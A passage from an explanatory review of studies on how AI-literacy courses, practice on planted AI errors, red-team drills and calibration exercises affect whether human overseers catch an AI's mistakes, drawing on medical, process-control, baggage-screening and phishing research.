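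These experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that people follow bad advice because they don't know the AI makes mistakes. At the end of the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, and those who had read the warning estimated 27%. The true rate was 17%. In the third experiment, over 80% of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, but they still followed about a third of the AI's wrong recommendations.

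### AI-literacy courses

A few sentences at the start of a task may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

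The physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI, 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted it.

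The trial cannot show whether the 20 hours of training worked, because every participant had taken the course. The 14-point gap measures how much damage wrong advice does after training. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the damage, or 14, in which case it achieved nothing. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from the help that the control group got from three extra sound recommendations, rather than from physicians being misled. The trial does show that a hospital can't treat a course of this length as sufficient protection.

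*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also had no untrained group. The researchers gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. So the students seemed to realise when the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

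*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) did include untrained pupils. The study tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school on how language models work, why they fail, and how to question their answers. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't attended used a chatbot to work on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

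The workshop seems to have changed what the pupils did:

- They accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among untrained pupils. They accepted good prompts about as often as the others did (74.4% and 79.2%).
- When they had accepted a poor prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%.
- Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct differed more between good and poor prompts.
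- They scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3.

The evidence for better sensitivity is weaker. Pupils' d′ for telling poor prompts from good ones was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. That would improve oversight, although spotting an incomplete prompt is a different skill from spotting a false answer.

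The comparison itself may also be unreliable. The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the trained classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test. The workshop also combined explanations with practice. Pupils worked in small groups, predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if it didn't. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit would have come from the explanations alone.

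Other research measures what people learn or intend, which is easier to change than how they respond to a wrong answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. People who saw the animation or the images said they were less likely to ask ChatGPT risky health questions. That might protect some people from harm, but it doesn't indicate whether they would recognise bad health advice if they asked anyway.

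Knowing more about AI might make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for a study of how AI-literate people handle bad advice, cites an experiment in which reading about AI made people 14.1 percentage points more likely to delegate decisions to it. The AI in that experiment improved people's results on average, so delegating more was probably sensible. But a course that makes people more comfortable with AI may not make them better at catching its mistakes. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident about how well they had done with ChatGPT. This is only a correlation, and confident people may rate their own AI literacy highly.

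### General and specific teaching

Warning overseers or teaching them about errors sometimes helps. Skitka and colleagues' training reduced commission errors, two of the tissue experiments found a benefit, and the French workshop probably helped. However, short, general messages have small and inconsistent effects, and when the errors are hard to see, such messages can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

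One problem with a general message is that it often tells overseers to do something they are already doing. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study mostly did check the agent's code, but in the wrong places. Telling them to verify the code would have changed little, because they needed to know what to verify.

Teaching overseers where an AI tends to make mistakes seems more promising than giving them a general warning. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong, and that 15 of those 20 are among the 100 scans of dense tissue. A warning that the AI is wrong 2% of the time gives a radiologist no reason to check one scan more carefully than another. A radiologist who knows the AI is weak on dense tissue can concentrate on those 100 scans, where 15% of the readings are wrong, and relax a little about the other 900, where fewer than 1% are. This knowledge improves sensitivity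 because it helps the radiologist tell risky outputs from safe ones. But it goes out of date if the developer fixes the weakness or an update creates a new one.

There is still little experimental support for specific teaching. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text reduced overreliance by cautioning people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. But Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which participants still followed the AI's wrong recommendations after learning about its limitations and likely sources of error. General texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru saw the opposite with their own pupils, and suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated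 systems in earlier experiments.

A warning may also work better if it stays visible throughout the task. Peters and Scharlau point to a study in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance, and they suspect it worked for this reason. If so, the improvement came from redesigning the screen rather than from training the overseer.

It is unknown whether longer courses work better than short ones. The two-hour workshop had better results than the four-minute text, but the two studies differed in almost everything else, including the pupils' age, the task and the amount of practice. A better test would offer the 20-hour course to a random half of a group of physicians now and to the other half later. Before the second half took the course, all of them would review a mix of right and wrong AI advice, first soon after the first half finished and again some months later. The physicians still waiting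 would provide the comparison that Qazi and colleagues' trial lacked.

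## Practising on real and planted errors

Failure exposure is training in which people see actual failures of the system they will oversee. A hospital might give new radiologists 50 practice scans that its AI has already read, five of them wrongly, and tell them after each scan whether they missed a mistake. Unlike a warning that the AI can be wrong, this practice shows them what a mistake looks like, takes them through the checks that reveal it, and lets them learn how many they miss.

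Seeing an AI make errors isn't always enough by itself to stop people from relying on it too much. In Vicente and Matute's third tissue experiment, most people who used the AI noticed its errors but kept following some of its wrong advice.

### The Berlin process-control experiments

Some of the clearest evidence on failure exposure comes from a series of experiments by Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, using the simulated space capsule described earlier. The capsule's automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks and proposes a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can cause commission errors, and a missing alarm can cause omission errors.

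Everyone in these experiments heard beforehand that the aid could fail, but only some of them practised on failures, so the results show what practice adds to a warning.

In 2008 Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 participants used a diagnostic aid. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible. Five participants, about a fifth of the total, still made a commission error in the test by following a wrong diagnosis. That is too few to compare the two groups reliably on this error. In work from 2006, the researchers had also noticed that practice on wrong diagnoses did not make people check the system more while the aid was reporting no fault.

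Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained people on missed alarms instead. Their 23 participants first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. They then practised with the aid for an hour, during which no alarm sounded for two of the ten faults for half of them, while the alarm always worked for the other half. Everyone then supervised the capsule for 100 minutes, and 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

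At the first missed alarm, 80% of the people who had only heard about failures overlooked the fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised. The practised group had also checked the system more often in the quiet minutes before earlier faults, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. By the second missed alarm the groups were almost level, at 22.2% and 18.2%. The unpractised group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. Practice therefore helped more people catch the first failure, which matters a great deal if that failure can kill someone.

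Practice on missed alarms did not help participants catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. At the end, 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, with little difference between the groups, even though the aid had missed two of the previous four faults and most participants had noticed at least one of those misses. By then the unpractised group had also met two missed alarms, so this was no longer a clean comparison between people with and without exposure.

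Bahner and colleagues consider this separation partly desirable. A system with an unreliable alarm may give excellent diagnoses, and an operator who distrusts everything it does will waste time. But the separation also means training has to include failures of every function people rely on.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), studied practice on a single kind of failure with 88 engineering students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. All of them received one at the end, after the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row. Of the 44 who had not met a wrong diagnosis before, 9 followed the final one, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on 11 errors, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

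The effect on checking lasted for the whole session. In their fuller account of the same experiment, Manzey and colleagues report that after one failure, the aid had to give about 20 correct diagnoses before people's trust in it recovered, and that their checking stayed high even then. Over two hours, people who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

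In contrast, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to lose their vigilance after a single correct task. This may be because the Berlin participants knew exactly which readings would confirm each diagnosis and only had to keep up a routine, while the programmers had to work out what to check for each task.

People can also follow a checking routine without taking in what they see. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 4 had opened every reading they needed but could not correctly report what those readings showed. A drill that rewards people for opening the right screens would reward these 4 as well.

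Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. During training, the aid was always right for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes missed faults for the third. In the test, everyone met both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had learned that any diagnosis the aid offered was correct. If so, practice on one kind of failure can do harm by making the rest of the system seem reliable.

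The experiments suggest that practising on one kind of AI failure protects people against that kind but helps little with others. The experiments were small and all used much the same task. Even so, a clinic that trains its doctors on an AI's false alarms should not count on them to find the cancers that the AI fails to mark.

### Rare weapons in airport baggage

Airport screeners have long practised on planted threats during their normal work. Software called threat image projection adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the weapon was fictitious, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it.

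Screeners need this practice because people often miss things they seldom see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is worrying for oversight because an AI's errors become rarer as it improves.

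In 2007 Wolfe's group traced the effect to people's criterion for reporting a target. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they became more reluctant to report one. This reluctance is a problem at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

Several of the group's attempts to correct the criterion failed. The group succeeded with short bursts of practice in which targets were frequent and people were told after each image whether they were right. They kept the better criterion afterwards, when targets were rare again and they got no feedback. The group later tried a burst on 125 newly trained American airport security officers, who searched simulated bags. The officers found more of the rare threats after the burst, but they all had it at the same point, so ordinary practice may explain some of the gain.

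This implies that planted errors could help AI overseers simply by making errors less rare, even if they taught overseers nothing about the AI. But the extra reviewing can take a lot of time. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, and the overseer misses 30% of the errors, or 3. To raise the error rate to 10%, the employer has to add 100 outputs with planted errors. If the miss rate then fell to 16%, as it did in the laboratory, the overseer would miss 1.6 real errors instead of 3. At five minutes per review, the 100 extra reviews would take about six hours for each additional real error caught.

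The change in criterion would also cause needless rejections. A short practice session at the start of a shift would need far fewer planted errors, and might be better if its effect lasts throughout the shift.

### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated ones and show a page of advice to anyone who falls for them. Researchers have studied this practice on a much larger scale than any drill with AI errors. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study at a large company whose business includes logistics and finance. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses the records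 of a research university.

| Study | Employees | Duration | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | Over 14,000 | 15 months | Advice page or no page after a failure, at random | 2,730 dangerous actions with the page, 2,155 without |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 months | Four kinds of advice page or an error message, at random | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower with training |
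| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | 3 years 8 months | The next email after a click and after no click, with statistical adjustment | A click raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 points |

In the company trial, employees in the group with the advice page took dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling a malicious attachment, 27% more often than the others. This may be because the page reassured them. In a survey after the trial, 43% of employees who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. The page was voluntary, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from compulsory training.

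The same trial included a redesign. Some employees saw a short warning on top of each simulated phishing email, saying that it looked suspicious. Employees who saw this warning took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 among those who saw none. A longer warning that listed the suspicious features did not do significantly better, with 893. The warnings had a much larger effect than any of the advice pages, but the comparison favours the redesign because the company knew which emails were fake and could put a warning on every one. A real filter misses some attacks, and those arrive with no warning.

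At UC San Diego Health, employees in the training groups had 9.5% lower odds of failing a phishing test (95% CI, 5.0% to 13.7%). The email used made far more difference than the training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

The benefit of doing the exercise is probably larger than the 1.7-point gain. Only people who clicked saw the advice, so in the early months most of the training group had received no training. Those who saw it rarely read it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

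People who completed an interactive session, in which they answered questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who started one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think some of this is real learning, because people who completed a static page showed no such advantage. But answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so people who completed the interactive session may already have been more conscientious.

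*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain's group, suggests that training helps, even though hardly anyone reads the advice, because it periodically reminds employees that phishing exists. The researchers concluded that phishing is more a problem of attention than of knowledge, even for the most susceptible employees. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, in which people know what a target looks like but need to keep expecting one.

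*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with simulated emails and immediate feedback reducing susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. A fall over time is hard to interpret because the difficulty of the emails may also have changed. At UC San Diego Health, switching from the vacation email to the password email would have cut failures by 94% without anyone learning anything. Only a comparison with untrained people who receive the same emails in the same months can separate learning from a change in difficulty.

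The university records also give reason to doubt that people learn from their own failures. Employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. However, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and being shown the advice page also made another click somewhat more likely, especially when the next email used similar persuasion. The Berlin results would lead us to expect the opposite, since practice should help most with similar emails. Some employees may have a lasting weakness for a particular kind of appeal, such as an urgent request from a manager, and the statistical adjustment might not fully account for it.

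The content of the advice page also seemed to matter. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely eliminated the tendency to click again, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. Every click led to an advice page, so there is no record of how people behaved after clicking without getting advice.

Differences in how people practised probably explain much of the contrast with Berlin. The students spent hours on one task and took most of their tests within hours of practising. The office workers were interrupted while doing something else and mostly closed the page. An employer that adds drills to a full workload is likely to get results closer to those of the phishing trials, unless it sets aside time for the drills.

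### Planting errors in an AI's output

A red team attacks its own organisation to test its defences. In a red-team drill for oversight, the team slips known errors into the AI outputs an overseer is reviewing and reveals them afterwards. For instance, a hospital could add a false finding to one AI report in a hundred and tell the doctor about it as soon as they had signed or rejected the report.

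Screening baggage and spotting phishing emails resemble overseeing an AI because the dangerous items are rare, look much like the harmless ones, and turn up while people are under pressure to get through the rest. But checking is an overseer's job, whereas most office workers open email to do some other job. Overseers may therefore take drills more seriously, in which case the phishing trials understate how much drills would help them.

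If an attacker emails 100 people at a company, one alert employee can protect the rest by reporting it, and Lain and colleagues estimate that the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. AI oversight often lacks this protection. A patient's scan, for example, may have only one human reviewer, so a drill that leaves a few people performing poorly is more dangerous in a hospital than in an email system.

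The most serious difference is that the people who plant weapons in baggage images know what weapons look like, while nobody has a complete list of an AI's errors. A red team can plant only the errors it has seen or can imagine. The errors it has seen are mostly ones that somebody caught, so they don't include the errors that everyone misses, which the overseer most needs to practise on.

The Berlin findings make this gap worse. If people get better only at catching the kinds of failure they practise on, drills will prepare overseers only for known errors. But once developers can describe an error precisely, they can often fix it or have software flag it. The long-term case for drills therefore depends on whether practising on known errors helps people catch unfamiliar ones, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

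A red team could reduce the problem by collecting errors that reviewers originally missed. Hospitals could use scans that the AI and the radiologist both cleared before the patient was found to have cancer. Software companies could use faults that passed review and later caused an outage. Real mistakes also work better than correct outputs that someone has edited to contain an error. If a red team changes one dose in a treatment plan, the rest of the plan may still assume the original dose, and overseers may learn to look for the mismatch instead of checking whether the dose is right.

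To test whether practice helps overseers catch unfamiliar kinds of error, an employer could train them on several kinds and leave one out. If trained overseers catch more errors of the omitted kind than untrained ones do, without rejecting more correct outputs, the practice has taught them something general.

Existing work with planted AI errors comes close to testing such drills. In medicine, Dratsch's and Qazi's groups supplied wrong advice to measure how much it misled doctors, not to train them. In programming, Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to training by showing participants results halfway through, but no comparison group went without them. Companies that label data have long mixed in items with known answers to check their workers. They could also mix in wrong labels suggested by an AI and immediately tell each worker which ones they had accepted.

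Planting errors in live work also creates a danger. If a doctor approves a planted overdose, the hospital must cancel it before it reaches the pharmacy. This is manageable when an output waits for a signature, but much harder when an AI agent acts as soon as the overseer approves, because the system would have to block the action without revealing the drill in advance. Overseers also need to treat every apparent error as real, since someone who has seen 20 planted errors might dismiss a real one as another drill.

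### Measuring the hit rate with planted errors

A drill can show how well oversight is working, even if nobody learns from it. In ordinary work, an employer sees the errors that overseers catch but can't directly count the ones they miss. When errors are planted, the employer can count how many of them were missed, because the red team knows where each planted error is.

The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed a way to use this in the 1970s, for estimating how many bugs remained in a program. Suppose a red team plants 50 errors and the overseer catches 30 of them, a hit rate of 60%. In the same period, the overseer catches 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 12 are about 60% of the total:

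estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ hit rate on planted errors = 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

About 8 real errors therefore got through. This estimate depends heavily on real errors being as hard to catch as planted ones. If the overseer catches only 40% of real errors, there were 30 of them, and 18 got through.

The phishing results show how easily a drill can mislead. A security team that sent only the password email at UC San Diego Health would have reported that 98% of employees resisted phishing, while one that sent only the vacation email would have reported 69%. A manager who wants a good score can get one by planting obvious errors, so someone else should choose the errors and keep their difficulty constant from one drill to the next.

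Small drills also give imprecise results. An overseer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true hit rate from about 45% to 74%. Most employers will therefore learn more from pooling a team's results than from ranking its members.

The red team can also measure the false-alarm rate by including outputs that experts have confirmed to be correct. An employer can then calculate sensitivity and criterion before and after a drill. The employer can also use the planted errors to test a redesign, by having half the team review them on the old screen and half on a new one, to see which screen helps people catch more errors before paying to install the new one everywhere.

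## Calibration exercises: learning when to trust oneself and when to trust the AI

A drill with planted errors shows overseers how many mistakes they miss. In a calibration exercise, they answer practice questions and also give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a typical case in which someone who feels 80% confident may be right only 65% of the time, and can learn to say 65% instead.

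Of the four steps in catching an error, these exercises mainly help overseers decide whether to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

### Two kinds of calibration

An overseer who disagrees with an AI has to judge which of them is more likely to be right. To do that, they need a realistic idea of how accurate both they and the AI are on that type of case.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour. The radiologist feels 80% sure and knows that the AI is right on 70% of such scans, so they keep their own answer. If they are right only 65% of the time when they feel that sure, they should have switched. Now suppose the radiologist's 80% is accurate, and the AI is right on 95% of all scans but only 60% of scans of dense tissue. A radiologist who knows only the 95% figure will switch to the AI's answer on a dense scan when they should have kept their own.

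The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can cause overreliance and misjudging one's own can cause underreliance. But either misjudgement can cause either problem. For example, the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch study thought so little of their own accuracy that they might have deferred too much even if they had judged the AI correctly.

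The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches what happens. Each answer counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Here is the calculation for an overseer who gives four answers:

| Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 80% | Right | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 70% | Wrong | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
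| 60% | Right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The average is 0.175. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the overseer had been 95% sure of the wrong answer, their score would have been 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. (Some forecasting tournaments add up the squared differences for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score.)

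The same formula works for the overseer's expectations of the AI. For each case, they estimate how likely the AI is to be right, and the outcome is 1 if the AI was right.

A perfectly calibrated overseer may still not know which cases to check. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. An overseer who says "75%" about every case is perfectly calibrated, but is no better off than someone who has read a general warning about the AI's error rate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.188. An overseer who says "90%" about the easy cases and "60%" about the hard ones is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.165 and knows to check the hard cases.

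### Feedback on one's own confidence

Feedback can improve calibration quickly. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments. In the first, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment, with only three sessions, had much the same result.

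Such fast learning suggests that people mostly picked up a simple correction, such as quoting lower percentages. That would improve their calibration but not their ability to tell their good answers from their bad ones. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. An overseer who has practised on general-knowledge questions may therefore remain just as overconfident about scans.

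A more recent study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had a slightly better result. It involved 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The training was not about football, so some of the skill seems to have transferred. However, the researchers called the study exploratory and relied on statistical matching to compare the students.

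The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which university teams competed to predict world events. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Their group, which included Philip Tetlock, won the tournaments by a wide margin. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) attributes the group's accuracy to training, putting forecasters in teams, and grouping the best performers together. The training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to average several estimates when they had them. Because training was one of three causes, the victory doesn't show how much it contributed.

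The tournaments avoided some weaknesses of earlier research. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) criticizes previous studies for relying on poorly motivated students and one-off tasks, which can't show whether an improvement lasts. But the forecasters had above-average intelligence and political knowledge. They also eventually found out whether each event had happened, whereas many overseers never learn which of their decisions were wrong.

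None of this involved an AI. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether better-calibrated self-confidence leads to better use of AI advice. Participants looked at short profiles of Americans and guessed whether each earned more than $50,000 a year.

One of their experiments compared three exercises among 241 people, without an AI. Participants either thought of reasons why their answer might be wrong, bet on their answers, or received feedback on 20 practice answers before the test. Thinking of reasons and receiving feedback improved calibration, but betting did not significantly help. People who did none of the exercises were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two successful groups did. So asking overseers whether they are well calibrated is unlikely to identify the ones who need training.

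In another experiment, 57 people received the feedback and 60 did not. Both groups then made 20 guesses with advice from an AI that was right on 15. Feedback reduced underreliance but not overreliance. When people initially disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback more often went with whichever side was more confident, but their final answers in these disagreements were not significantly more accurate.

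The feedback group was more accurate overall, but mostly because its members were better at the task before they saw any advice. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. They had also seen the correct answers for 20 extra profiles, so they may have learned more about incomes than about their own accuracy.

However, feedback increased mistakes when the AI's stated confidence was misleading, either because it was sure and wrong or because it was unsure and right. Following whichever of the two, person or AI, is more confident is a sensible rule, but it fails in these cases. The cases where the AI is sure and wrong are the dangerous ones for oversight, but only one of the 20 profiles was like this, while in six the AI was unsure and right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often calibrated people would catch an AI's confident errors.

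### Showing people their own mistakes

People who overrate themselves might stop doing so if they saw their mistakes. In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gaole He's group at Delft University of Technology tested this on 249 people recruited online. Each participant answered two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

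Between the two sets, all participants answered four more questions, and the AI was right on two of them. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, these questions served as a tutorial. They saw the correct answer to each question, and if they had answered wrongly, they also read why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half received no feedback. Separately, half of all participants saw the AI's advice explained throughout by highlights on the five pieces of text that had most influenced it.

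In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. They used the AI's advice less well than people who estimated their score correctly, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate estimators. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 27% of the time, compared with 41%.

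Part of this gap is an artefact of how the researchers formed the groups. Someone who guesses that they got four answers right has overestimated if they got two and underestimated if they got six. The people classed as overestimating will therefore tend to be those who did badly, regardless of how they rate themselves.

The same problem affects the main evidence on the tutorial, which compares people's results before and after it:

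| Group, by first-set estimate | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score (37 people) | 73%, then 55% | 68%, then 45% | 72%, then 30% |
| Overestimated their score (50 people) | 46%, then 51% | 24%, then 36% | 29%, then 52% |

The researchers suggest that the tutorial helped people who overrated themselves and harmed those who underrated themselves, perhaps by making them feel superior to the AI. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because people who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six, even if they learn nothing. It may also explain part of the apparent improvement in self-assessment. The 87 people in the table misjudged their first score by an average of 1.67 questions and their second by 1.14, but the analysis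 left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

The random assignment allows a fairer test. In the second set, people who had taken the tutorial did not differ clearly from those who hadn't, either in accuracy or in how well they used the AI's advice. The highlights made no clear difference either, alone or with the tutorial. The harm and the benefit may have cancelled out, as the researchers believe, or four questions with feedback may have done very little.

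### Debugging the AI's explanations

The tutorial was mostly about people's own mistakes, and their trust in the AI barely changed. In a follow-up, *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people about the AI's mistakes instead. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on eight out of ten reviews. The words that most influenced the AI appeared in colour.

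Between two sets of ten reviews, about three-quarters of the participants debugged the AI on eight others. They said whether its verdict was correct and changed the colours on words they thought it had misread. After each review, they learned what they had missed. The AI's verdict was right on four of the eight, and its highlights were useful on four. The rest judged eight reviews in the ordinary way.

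The debugging did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy, and they used its advice slightly worse afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, down from 38%, and kept their own answer in 61% of cases where they were right and it was wrong, down from 64%. After training, they therefore rejected about 70% of the correct advice that contradicted them and only 61% of the wrong advice, so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart.

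These participants already trusted the AI too little. Across the whole experiment, they put its score at 5.8 out of 10 when it was really 8, and they expected their own final answers to score higher than the AI's. The debugging exercise then showed them an AI that was wrong half the time. He and colleagues chose that rate partly to avoid revealing how accurate the AI was, but it may have reinforced a belief that was already too pessimistic. People who saw the AI's worst cases first showed the clearest drop in reliance, though the order of the reviews made no statistically significant difference.

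Overseers need to see many AI errors to learn what they look like, but a drill with many errors may lead them to conclude that the AI fails that often in normal use. An employer could tell them the real error rate, or follow the drill with a set of cases in which the AI errs at that rate.

### Teaching by example where an AI errs

A better exercise might teach people which cases the AI gets wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a method for this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They assume that people handle a new case by remembering similar ones. Their algorithm labels each past case by whether the person or the AI is more likely to get it right. It then looks for clusters of similar cases with the same label, and repeatedly picks the example that would prevent the most remaining mistakes if taught. If people learned exactly as the researchers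 assume, the chosen examples would produce at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set.

The learner goes through four steps with each example:

1. They answer the question or let the AI answer it.
2. They see the correct answer, the AI's answer, and which of the two of them they should have relied on.
3. They see two contrasting examples that mark the edge of the cluster, along with words that are typical of it.
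4. They write down a rule, such as "The AI is bad at questions about soccer", which they can look up later.

The researchers tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 learned from nine examples. Another 50 received simpler teaching, without the contrasting examples. The last 50 received no teaching but, unlike the taught groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

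| Group | Overall score | Score when answering themselves | Score when letting the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full teaching | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Simpler teaching | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

(The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.)

With full teaching, people became better at choosing which questions to answer themselves, but not at choosing which to leave to the AI. The AI alone would have scored 46.7, so handing it questions at random would have worked almost as well as their choices. The untaught group may have done better here because its members could use the AI's answer whenever it matched their own.

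The half of the full-teaching group who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the others, though people who write good rules may also be better readers. When they let the AI answer, they scored only 53.4. The AI never failed on its good topics, so they could have scored close to 100 by following their own rules on the topics they had studied. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar says that people didn't always follow the rules they had written, and the researchers do not know why. Simulated learners who remembered and followed every lesson did far better. Four examples raised their accuracy on an image-sorting task from 91.0% to 96.3%, when the best possible was 97.9%.

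People who know where an AI fails may not act on that knowledge. This weakens the case for teaching them about specific failures, although a 2023 onboarding experiment tested such teaching together with on-screen reminders.

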